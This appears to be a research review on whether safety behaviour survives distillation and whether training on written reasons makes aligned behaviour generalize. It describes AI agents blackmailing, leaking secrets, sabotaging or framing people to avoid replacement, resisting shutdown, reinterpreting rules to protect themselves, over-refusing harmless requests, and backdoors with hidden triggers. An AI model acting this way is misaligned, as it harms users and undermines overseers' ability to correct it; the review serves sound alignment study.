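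*Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) tests this with a Llama-3 8B student trained on a teacher's answers to medical questions. The teacher was Meditron-7B. On 50 harmful medical requests, a classifier flagged 23 of the student's replies as unsafe before training and 43 afterwards, compared with 33 of the teacher's. A perfect copy of the teacher would also have given 33 unsafe replies, so copying its faults explains at most half of the student's decline. The rest must come from the training itself or from chance, since 50 requests is a small sample. The paper calls the teacher aligned, although it gave more unsafe replies than the student did before training.

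### An audit without the teacher

Most of the evidence is less complete. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, with instruction-tuned models of similar size. Four of the reasoning models were R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek trained on text from its large model DeepSeek-R1. Another group, s1.1, is listed in the paper under supervised fine-tuning, but these models are also students of DeepSeek-R1 because they learned from solutions it wrote. The table gives the average for each group.

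| Test | Instruction-tuned baseline | R1-Distill | s1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, ordinary prompts | 17.72% | 20.28% | 41.93% |
| Stereotyped replies, ordinary prompts | 4.91% | 10.50% | 4.46% |
| Stereotyped replies, general jailbreak prompts | 1.82% | 8.75% | 6.85% |
| Refusal to answer simple moral questions | 0.52% | 32.00% | 82.73% |
| Refusal to answer questions past the knowledge cutoff | 24.52% | 8.15% | 77.39% |
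| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.36% | 5.12% | 82.72% |

The R1-Distill models gave stereotyped replies more than twice as often as the baseline on ordinary prompts. They refused only 8.15% of questions about news from after their training data ended, although admitting ignorance is usually the right response to such questions. On a separate set of harmful requests, the baseline resisted 80% and the distilled versions resisted 20%.

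Privacy improved in a test where the prompt contained personal details of five people and the model had to decide whether to reveal them. Even after three examples of the assistant revealing such details, the R1-Distill models leaked them in 49.70% of cases, compared with 96.53% for the baseline.

Kini and colleagues made all these comparisons with the baseline and never tested DeepSeek-R1, so the results can't show what the students failed to inherit. The students copied DeepSeek-R1 faithfully if it refuses 8% of questions past its cutoff, but they lost most of its tendency to refuse if it refuses 40%.

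The baseline models also differ from the R1-Distill models before distillation, because the baselines had been instruction-tuned. DeepSeek's documentation lists the R1-Distill models' starting points as Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had not had that training. Distillation therefore couldn't have removed any safeguards that the baselines gained from instruction tuning. The audit is still useful to someone choosing between a distilled model and an instruction-tuned one.

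The two groups of students had the same teacher, but one group refused far fewer questions from after the cutoff than the baseline, and the other refused far more. The teacher's tendencies can't explain both results, so the starting models, the training data or the amount of training must matter a great deal. The s1.1 models also answered almost none of the news questions correctly, including those from before the cutoff, which suggests general damage rather than a specific change in their values.

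Kini and colleagues propose that these problems come from behavioural drift, which they measure as the KL divergence from the baseline. But KL divergence measures the size of a change, and a large change can be harmless. Their figures fit the proposal only loosely. On ordinary toxicity prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model had a divergence of 357, and the reinforcement learning model of the same size had 346. Yet average toxicity was 20.28% for the distilled group and 31.37% for the reinforcement learning group.

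### Why students miss rare behaviour

Transfer may be uneven partly because some properties affect the teacher's output more often than others. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad property with a conditional one. For the broad property, they trained teachers on questions from a science benchmark, either GPQA or ARC-Challenge. For the conditional one, they trained teachers to have a backdoor, a hidden rule that made them refuse any request containing a trigger and behave normally otherwise.

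Students then learned from number lists or from answers to ordinary questions, neither of which directly taught the benchmark or the backdoor. Some trained on the teacher's text and others on its token probabilities. The table shows averages over four students, two Qwen models and two Gemma models. The backdoored teachers refused 99% to 100% of triggered requests.

| What the student learned from | GPQA accuracy | ARC accuracy | Refusals after the trigger |
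|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 26.3% | 72.7% | 0.8% |
| Text of number lists | 29.4% | 75.1% | 1.1% |
| Probabilities for number lists | 28.2% | 74.7% | 5.0% |
| Text of ordinary answers | 31.1% | 75.9% | 1.1% |
| Probabilities for ordinary answers | 31.1% | 75.2% | 57.5% |

Benchmark knowledge transferred through text, while the backdoor hardly transferred at all unless the student saw token probabilities.

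The evidence for the broad property is uneven. As a control, Mansurov and colleagues trained the smallest student on number lists from a teacher that had not been trained on the benchmark. On GPQA, this control student scored 28.28% and the student of the benchmark-trained teacher scored 29.80%, a difference of three questions out of 198. The gap on ARC was much more convincing, with 47.44% for the control and 56.31% for the other student. Most of the experiments used a single training run.

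A broad property slightly changes many of the teacher's word choices, so even a modest dataset contains plenty of evidence of it. A backdoor changes almost nothing until its trigger appears. Suppose a student trains on 3,000 answers, and 300 of the prompts contain a word from the trigger. On those prompts, the backdoor raises the teacher's chance of opening with a refusal from 0.001% to 0.1%. With one sampled answer per prompt, there is a 74% chance that none of those 300 answers opens with a refusal, which would leave the student no example to learn from. Training on the teacher's token probabilities instead would give the student evidence of the hundredfold increase on all 300 prompts.

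With unlimited sampled answers, the two kinds of training would teach the same thing, because their training loss is the same on average.

The results for different triggers fit this account. The trigger in the table was made up of common words ("name", "difference" and "many"), so parts of it could appear in ordinary prompts. When the trigger was the invented word "BadMagic", students that learned from probabilities for ordinary answers refused only 21.5% of triggered requests on average.

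Those students could also learn to refuse mainly when a trigger was present. The Gemma-4B student refused 85.5% of requests with the common-word trigger and only 4% without it. The smaller Gemma-2B student, which didn't share the teacher's starting weights, still refused 56.5% of requests with the trigger.

### Safeguards that rarely apply

Like a backdoor, a rule against helping with biological weapons has no visible effect on most requests. If a student trains on the teacher's answers about code and mathematics, its dataset may contain no case where the rule applied. Similarly, an observer cannot infer a teacher's reward in situations the teacher never visits. We should therefore expect a student to inherit the teacher's everyday manner more reliably than the teacher's responses to emergencies or rare types of misuse.

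The backdoor is only partly comparable to a normal refusal. It used arbitrary trigger words and one fixed refusal sentence, whereas a normal refusal depends on the meaning of the request and draws on knowledge the student may already have. A tendency to refuse also behaves partly like a broad trait. When König and colleagues weakened it in a teacher, students with the same base model became more compliant after training on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts.

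Studies of ordinary safety training often find that some safety is lost in distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless tasks made already aligned students more useful but weakened their own safeguards, making them more likely to comply with harmful requests. In *DART* (2026), which trains models to judge when demographic differences are relevant to a question, a student learned its teacher's reasoning but not the constraints that kept the teacher's output safe. The paper hypothesises that distillation may favour explicit task knowledge over implicit constraints.

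Training a student on safe answers doesn't guarantee that it will be safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training on a safer teacher's responses made students less safe, though it was meant to protect them. It also cites an anonymous study in which distillation from logits damaged safety about 50% more than distillation from text.

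That seems to conflict with the backdoor results, where token probabilities transferred more of the teacher's refusals. Both could be true, because token probabilities give the student a stronger signal about how the teacher handles the training prompts. If those prompts rarely call for a refusal, that signal may move the student further from its original safeguards. Testing this would require varying the prompts and the type of training separately.

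Other experiments show that safety can transfer when a developer sets out to transfer it. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B, a teacher whose safety training began during pre-training, and students based on SmolLM2-1.7B. It measured how often attacks succeeded before and after further fine-tuning, which often weakens safeguards. Transfer required both a safety-pretrained teacher and on-policy distillation. Two larger Llama students with different tokenizers also benefited, but less.

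*SafeSteer* (2026) also used on-policy distillation, with a teacher steered so strongly towards refusal that it rejected nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. The student became safer without starting to reject harmless requests. Since the teacher barely distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, the student's ability to do so must have come from its earlier training or from how the researchers applied the teacher's signal.

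*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that some larger and more capable teachers were worse at aligning certain students, so size is a poor guide to choosing a teacher. A developer who wants a safeguard to transfer should therefore include prompts that call for it and test whether the student has acquired it.

### Copying proprietary models

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) raised doubts that copying would transfer much ability. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's, but more targeted tests found little improvement on tasks that the training data didn't cover well. The students had mostly learned ChatGPT's style, including some of its restraint, and their output was less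 toxic than the original models'.

Distillation has since become much better at transferring ability. R1-Distill-7B, which learned from a teacher's written reasoning, solved more than half of the AIME 2024 problems before Feng and colleagues trained it further. The scale of distillation has also grown. In a joint advisory, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, and call distillation the "critical core" of the companies' AI development. The capabilities they list include software engineering, mathematics and tool use. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations.

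The concern has thus almost reversed, because copies can now acquire much of a teacher's ability, but it is unclear whether they also acquire its restraint. Anthropic said in its October 2026 announcement that copying doesn't create "proportionally robust safeguards". This is weaker than its February prediction that copies would probably lose Claude's safeguards, since the October claim could be true even if some of them carried over.

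Neither announcement reports a test of a copied model. A direct test would compare Claude, a model trained on its outputs, and the same model trained without those outputs. The closest independent evidence comes from open models and is mixed. The medical experiment supports Anthropic's prediction, but the work on safety pre-training shows that a student can acquire safeguards if its developer wants them.

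An illicit copier may not want the teacher's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the Chinese companies it accused of illicit distillation mainly sought coding, reasoning and tool use. A copier can also discard any refusals it receives. Some safeguards, such as systems that monitor accounts for misuse, can't transfer through distillation because they are outside the model.

Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, in effect using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. This transfers the teacher's judgement more directly than copying its answers, but whoever writes the rubrics decides what the teacher judges. A copier can also use a teacher to instil values that the teacher's developer would reject. DeepSeek allegedly had Claude rewrite politically sensitive questions in forms acceptable to censors, probably to steer its own models away from such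 topics.

Anthropic's prediction is therefore plausible, but more because of what copiers choose to collect than because safeguards can't be copied.

### Repairing a student afterwards

In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) propose a way to repair a distilled model without its teacher or the original training data, which a developer may not have. They target truthfulness and machine ethics (agreement with common moral judgements), which they say can both decline in distillation. They give no scores for the teachers, so their results don't show that either did.

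The repair uses pairs of better and worse statements. In one pair, the better statement is about borrowing money and paying it back, and the worse one is about never returning it. Training on such pairs alone could damage other abilities, so the method limits changes that would affect the student's predictions on unrelated text. It updates the weights $\theta$ by

$$\theta_{\text{new}} \approx \theta - \eta\,(G + \mu I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_{\text{pref}}(\theta)$$

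where $L_{\text{pref}}$ falls as the student comes to favour the better statements, and $\eta$ sets the size of the update. The matrix $G$ describes how strongly changes to the weights affect predictions on the unrelated text, and $\mu$ keeps the update from becoming too large. Suppose two directions of change would improve the student's preferences equally, but $G$ is 9 for one and 0 for the other. With $\mu = 1$, the method moves only a tenth as far in the first direction as in the second.

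Shubham and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 students with up to 760 million parameters and Qwen students with up to 1.2 billion. Scores for the two properties improved by 1.58% to 8.55%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, worsened by at most 1.56%.

These improvements are small. The truthfulness score of the largest GPT-2 student, where lower is better, fell from 6.29 to 5.99. The score appears to be the log-odds of the worse answer against the better one. If so, the repaired student still favours false answers, because its score is positive. The test questions came from the same datasets as the repair data, so the results provide little evidence about new situations. The tables don't include ordinary preference training, so they don't show whether the more complicated method preserves ability any better.

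Trying to repair a student's alignment can also make it worse. Tang and Yen found that DPO made their students avoid harm more often, but supervised training on safety examples sharply reduced harm avoidance in all four students they tested. It also made them comply with more harmful requests and lowered their accuracy on held-out questions.

| Property | Training channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
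| Benchmark knowledge | Teacher's text or token probabilities | Transferred in part |
| Refusal after a hidden trigger | Teacher's text | Almost none transferred |
| Refusal after a hidden trigger | Token probabilities for ordinary answers | Transferred strongly when the trigger used common words |
| Safety on harmful medical requests | Teacher's text | Student became less safe than its teacher and its starting point |
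| Safety from pre-training | On-policy distillation | Transferred, but less well between model families |
| Avoidance of stereotypes | Teacher's text (R1-Distill) | Worse than the baseline; teacher not tested |
| Protection of personal data | Teacher's text (R1-Distill) | Better than the baseline; teacher not tested |

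## Does teaching the reasons behind behaviour make it generalize as intended?

Besides copying a teacher's actions or training on its scores, a student model can learn from a written explanation of why the behaviour is right. Experiments with such explanations test whether behaviour alone determines a student's motive, though they don't transfer a value function. If it did, students trained on the same examples would act alike in new situations, whatever reasons their developers had given for those examples.

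### The same code for a different purpose

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues return to an experiment that Betley led in 2025. The researchers trained models to answer programming requests with insecure code, without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in areas unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

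In a control, the assistant's replies stayed the same, but the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on secure programming. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Both groups of models learned to produce the same code, so the comparison isolates the effect of the requests. The researchers' explanation was that an assistant could answer the new requests this way without any malicious intent.

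The stated purpose may not need to be a good one, however. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example of insecure code and removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code but showed far less misalignment elsewhere. Tan and colleagues suggest that such a line makes the bad code less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. A line saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error also reduced the misalignment, but a similarly worded line that didn't mention the error did not. They think the teaching purpose works in the same way. If so, the context limits the damage by accounting for the behaviour, and the model need not have learned a good reason for it. They also report early evidence that this technique reduces the transfer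 of hidden traits, like the fondness for owls that student models picked up from number lists.

The teaching purpose did not remove all of the misalignment either. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the control data again and found almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. But when they added a note about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes to the same questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. GPT-4o was barely affected, at 0.3%, and models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the note. In GPT-4.1, the benign purpose had partly tied the misalignment to contexts resembling the training data, so an ordinary test would miss it.

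### Explanations before examples

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, used explanations to choose which motive a model learns. A Model Spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. Between pre-training and training on examples, they also train the model on a large collection of synthetic documents about its spec. These include memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

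In the simplest experiment, researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on different documents, then on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The first copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordable, accessible products, and the second's by a liking for American culture. After the chat training, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The chats were consistent with both motives, and the documents determined which one the model learned. The Decoder adds that the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because mentioning the two together wasn't enough.

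An obvious objection is that a model that has read thousands of documents in favour of affordability might prefer cheap things anyway, without connecting this to cheese. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that documents alone had a weaker effect than documents followed by the chats. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, propose a stricter test. If $T$ is how often a model shows the value, they calculate

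$$\big(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats only}}\big) - \big(T_{\text{documents only}} - T_{\text{neither}}\big)$$

The score is positive only if the documents have a larger effect when the chats follow them. For example, a model might prefer the affordable option 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% after the chats alone, 60% after the documents alone and 80% after both. The documents then add 35 points with the chats and 20 points without them, so the score is 15 points.

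Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models, with both values. Six of the twelve scores were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. Llama had the largest score for pro-American views, 16 points, but a negligible one for affordability. The researchers had to reconstruct some of the data and scoring, and they trained each model only once. Still, the cheese result seems to depend heavily on the model and the value.

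### Agents about to be replaced

The main safety experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* tested for agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something unethical to protect itself or its goals. The model ran a company's email, discovered that the company might replace it, and could prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The spec discussed why fear of termination distorts judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The training examples were single replies in ordinary conversations, quite unlike the test.

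| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples with written reasoning | 5% | 7% |

The figures show how often the models misbehaved. Reading documents about the principles first made the examples much more effective. The table doesn't compare teaching reasons with not teaching them, because the examples in the middle row already include the thinking that leads to each reply. Documents followed by examples without any reasoning also worked better than examples with reasoning but no documents.

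More examples can partly make up for missing documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that models trained on the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to do equally well. On Qwen3-32B, however, a large number of examples with reasoning closed the gap, and both methods brought misalignment so close to zero that the test was too easy to tell them apart. For that model, the documents may have reduced the number of examples needed without teaching anything that enough examples with reasoning couldn't.

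They also compared three versions of a spec with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added detailed subrules to match the length of the version with reasons. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the reasons were more effective against what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify harm. In The Decoder's example, a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action that a rule is meant to prevent. With Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of policy misuse was 20% with rules alone, 12% with subrules and 2% with reasons. With Qwen3-32B, it was 6%, 2% and 0%.

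This is some of the better evidence that explanations do more than add detail, since the two longer specs were the same length. But it covers only one type of misalignment, and the researchers did not test the method under reinforcement learning.

### Explanations inside the examples

Anthropic studied the same problem because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 scenarios much like those used to test it for misalignment. In the training scenarios, the assistant always passed up an unethical way to reach its goal. The average rate of misalignment fell only from 22% to 15% across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

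They then generated new replies to such scenarios with extra instructions, for example to think carefully about its role and to be open about uncertainty. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant still always passed up the unethical option, but now it also discussed its values and obligations. Training on these replies reduced misalignment to about 3%. (The discussion was in the visible reply, since the model's separate thinking mode was off.)

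This procedure resembles self-distillation, with the instructed model as the teacher. Copying the teacher's text worked much better when the teacher had written down its reasons, but the text also changed in other ways. In one printed example, the instructed model also decides to document the situation and raise its concerns through proper channels, actions a student could copy without understanding why.

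De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tried a much simpler version. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics answers with boxed final results and checked whether it would also box answers to other questions, such as requests for gift ideas.

| Sentence before each training answer | Boxed answers outside mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 10.3% |
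| A statement that the model always boxes its final answer | 94.5% |
| A neutral remark about the question being one of a set | 62.5% |

The statement made the behaviour generalize, apparently because the model learned to write it and then act consistently with it. But the neutral remark had more than half as much effect, and de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain why. Other neutral sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, so some of the benefit of adding an explanation may be unrelated to its meaning. The statement also describes a policy rather than a reason for one.

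Their other experiments used fuller reasons. Models expressed more concern for animals when the training replies explained why animal suffering matters than when the same advice came with ordinary practical reasons. The method also worked for an undesirable trait, resistance to shutdown, which was strongest when the training replies argued most explicitly for the model's own continued operation. Explanations seem to strengthen whatever motive they describe, whether it is good or bad.

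In both experiments, reasons written by GPT-4.1 transferred the trait more strongly than reasons the student had rewritten itself, but they also lowered the student's score more on a set of difficult science questions. In a separate experiment with the impermanence spec, de la Fuente and Conmy recovered most of the lost ability by mixing in the student's own answers to unrelated requests from the start of training.

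### Training close to the test

Kutasov and colleagues warn that a low misalignment rate on a test can be misleading. They reduced the measured rate to about 1% by training on more scenarios that resembled the tests. Yet training on such scenarios did not reduce misalignment in held-out automated audits, which covered a wider range of bad behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios like these, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them.

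Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice worked better. The assistant has no tools and nothing at stake in these conversations, so they look very different from the tests. A model trained on only 3 million tokens of this data did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of the near-copies, and it did better in the broader audit.

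The quality of the advice was essential. Claude had rewritten each reply to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, misalignment fell only from the original 22% to 19%. So good explanations made a difference when the situations stayed the same, but whether the improvement extended beyond the test depended on using unfamiliar situations.

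The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories describe a character's reasons as well as its actions, and most have nothing to do with blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Afterward, the model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself, which suggests that it hadn't fully adopted the values it read about.

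### When two motives lead to different actions

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. The most thorough challenge is by Baines and colleagues, who built a fictional world so that models couldn't rely on what they had read elsewhere. In this world, an AI clerk assigns trading voyages to ships' crews using either the Charter or the profit rule. Under the Charter, the clerk excludes any crew that lacks the necessary skill or specialty, or that has already made three voyages that week. It then picks the remaining crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. Under the profit rule, it picks the cheapest crew.

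Each model first trained on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, documents about clerks who maximize profit, or unrelated text. All the models then trained on 8,192 assignments for which both rules pick the same crew, and were tested on assignments for which the rules pick different crews. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, chose the Charter's crew.

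| What the model read first | All assignments ambiguous | 2% favour profit | 2% favour the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter documents | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit documents | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When every assignment was ambiguous, the documents largely determined the model's motive, as in the cheese experiment. The model trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. But replacing 164 assignments with ones that favoured profit over the Charter cut Charter choices from 90% to 13%. Training on roughly five times as many documents raised that figure only to 17%.

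The effect was weaker in the other direction. After 164 assignments that favoured the Charter, the profit model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter's crew 38% of the time. These figures don't support Baines and colleagues' description of the preference as reversing in both directions. Without the profit documents, the model chose the cheapest crew 9% of the time, so the documents still had a large influence in this case.

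The 2% also matters more than its size suggests, because those 164 assignments were the only ones that distinguished the two rules. Only profit fit all 8,192 assignments, so a student that learned a single rule to fit them all would have to learn profit, whatever it had read.

That defence doesn't apply to another experiment, in which Baines and colleagues repeated the test of agents facing replacement. The training examples in this experiment directly taught the spec, but the researchers replaced some of them with replies that opposed it. With 2% opposing replies, misalignment rose from 6% to 31% in the Qwen2.5-32B model trained on the documents. With 20%, it reached 67%, the same as with no alignment training. The documents still helped, since misalignment with 2% opposing replies was 65% in a model that wasn't trained on them. Qwen3-32B was more resistant, and its misalignment returned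 to its original level only when 80% of the replies opposed the spec. Real training data always contains some mistakes, so the result for Qwen2.5-32B is a serious concern.

Asking the models about their values would not have revealed the change. The Charter model that had seen the 164 profit assignments recited the rules as accurately and readily as the one that hadn't, and was about as likely to say it preferred following rules to making money. To detect the change, a developer has to test what the model does when following the rules conflicts with making money.

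### Rules that nobody demonstrated

Explanations would be most useful for behaviour that the examples don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues trained models on assignments that always followed the Charter, but in which two of its seven clauses never affected the choice. The documents described all seven. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses correctly in 53% of cases with the documents and 19% without them. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models followed the other five clauses almost perfectly with or without the documents.

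In the experiment with ambiguous assignments, removing the worked examples from the documents eliminated about two thirds of the benefit. Gemma 3 12B chose the Charter's crew 65% of the time after reading the usual documents, 37% after reading documents that only described the rules and how clerks regard them, and 22% after reading unrelated text.

A second fictional setting gave a worse result. The researchers invented a programming language called Python 4 and wrote documents covering eight of its rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons. They then trained models on programs that used only four of the rules. Use of the other four fell from 75% to 50% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 48% to 9% for the smallest model, apparently because the models had learned to avoid rules that the example programs didn't use.

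These experiments test whether a model applies rules it has read, not whether it can work out what to do from a reason. Python 4's rules are arbitrary conventions. The Charter documents mostly describe the clerk's whole purpose as following the Charter exactly, and nobody could deduce from that how the Charter breaks ties. If the documents had explained that the Charter exists to share work fairly, a model might have inferred the weekly limit without a demonstration. Such documents would be closer to the spec with reasons in *Model Spec Midtraining*, but the stress test doesn't include them.

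Baines and colleagues conclude that training a model on documents first helps when later training already specifies the behaviour fully. They don't consider it a comprehensive fix when later training leaves the behaviour partly unspecified, because a few conflicting examples can override what the documents taught, and rules that weren't demonstrated carry over only weakly. They acknowledge that they ran most conditions once, tested few model families, and may have used weaker methods than those available to the leading laboratories.

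### What happens in later training

Developers usually follow such training with reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefit of constitution documents lasted through it, and that the models improved further. But their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also favoured. Baines and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning on the ambiguous assignments, where both motives earn the same reward. When models answered without reasoning first, the Charter documents made a difference of only 8%, and the models chose the cheapest crew more than half the time. When they could reason, they sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway.

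OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar loss. The researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of articles and stories in which AI systems choose either good or bad actions, with explanations of why. They then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. After this, the two kinds of documents still led to different answers on multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios. On more realistic tests the difference mostly disappeared, and on some of them the model trained on documents about bad behaviour did better. The researchers deliberately left out safety training, so the model never saw examples of good behaviour for the documents to explain. The result is therefore stronger evidence against replacing such examples with documents than against using both.

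Even harmless training can weaken the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy further trained the Qwen3-32B models from *Model Spec Midtraining* on the model's own answers to everyday requests. The model that had been trained only on examples lost up to 88% of its improvement in agentic misalignment, while the one that had also been trained on the documents lost up to 39%. They ran this once for each model, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the explanations seem to have made the behaviour more durable.

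Good behaviour may also generalize without written reasons. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements that extended beyond the areas used in training and persisted when users tried to undermine them.
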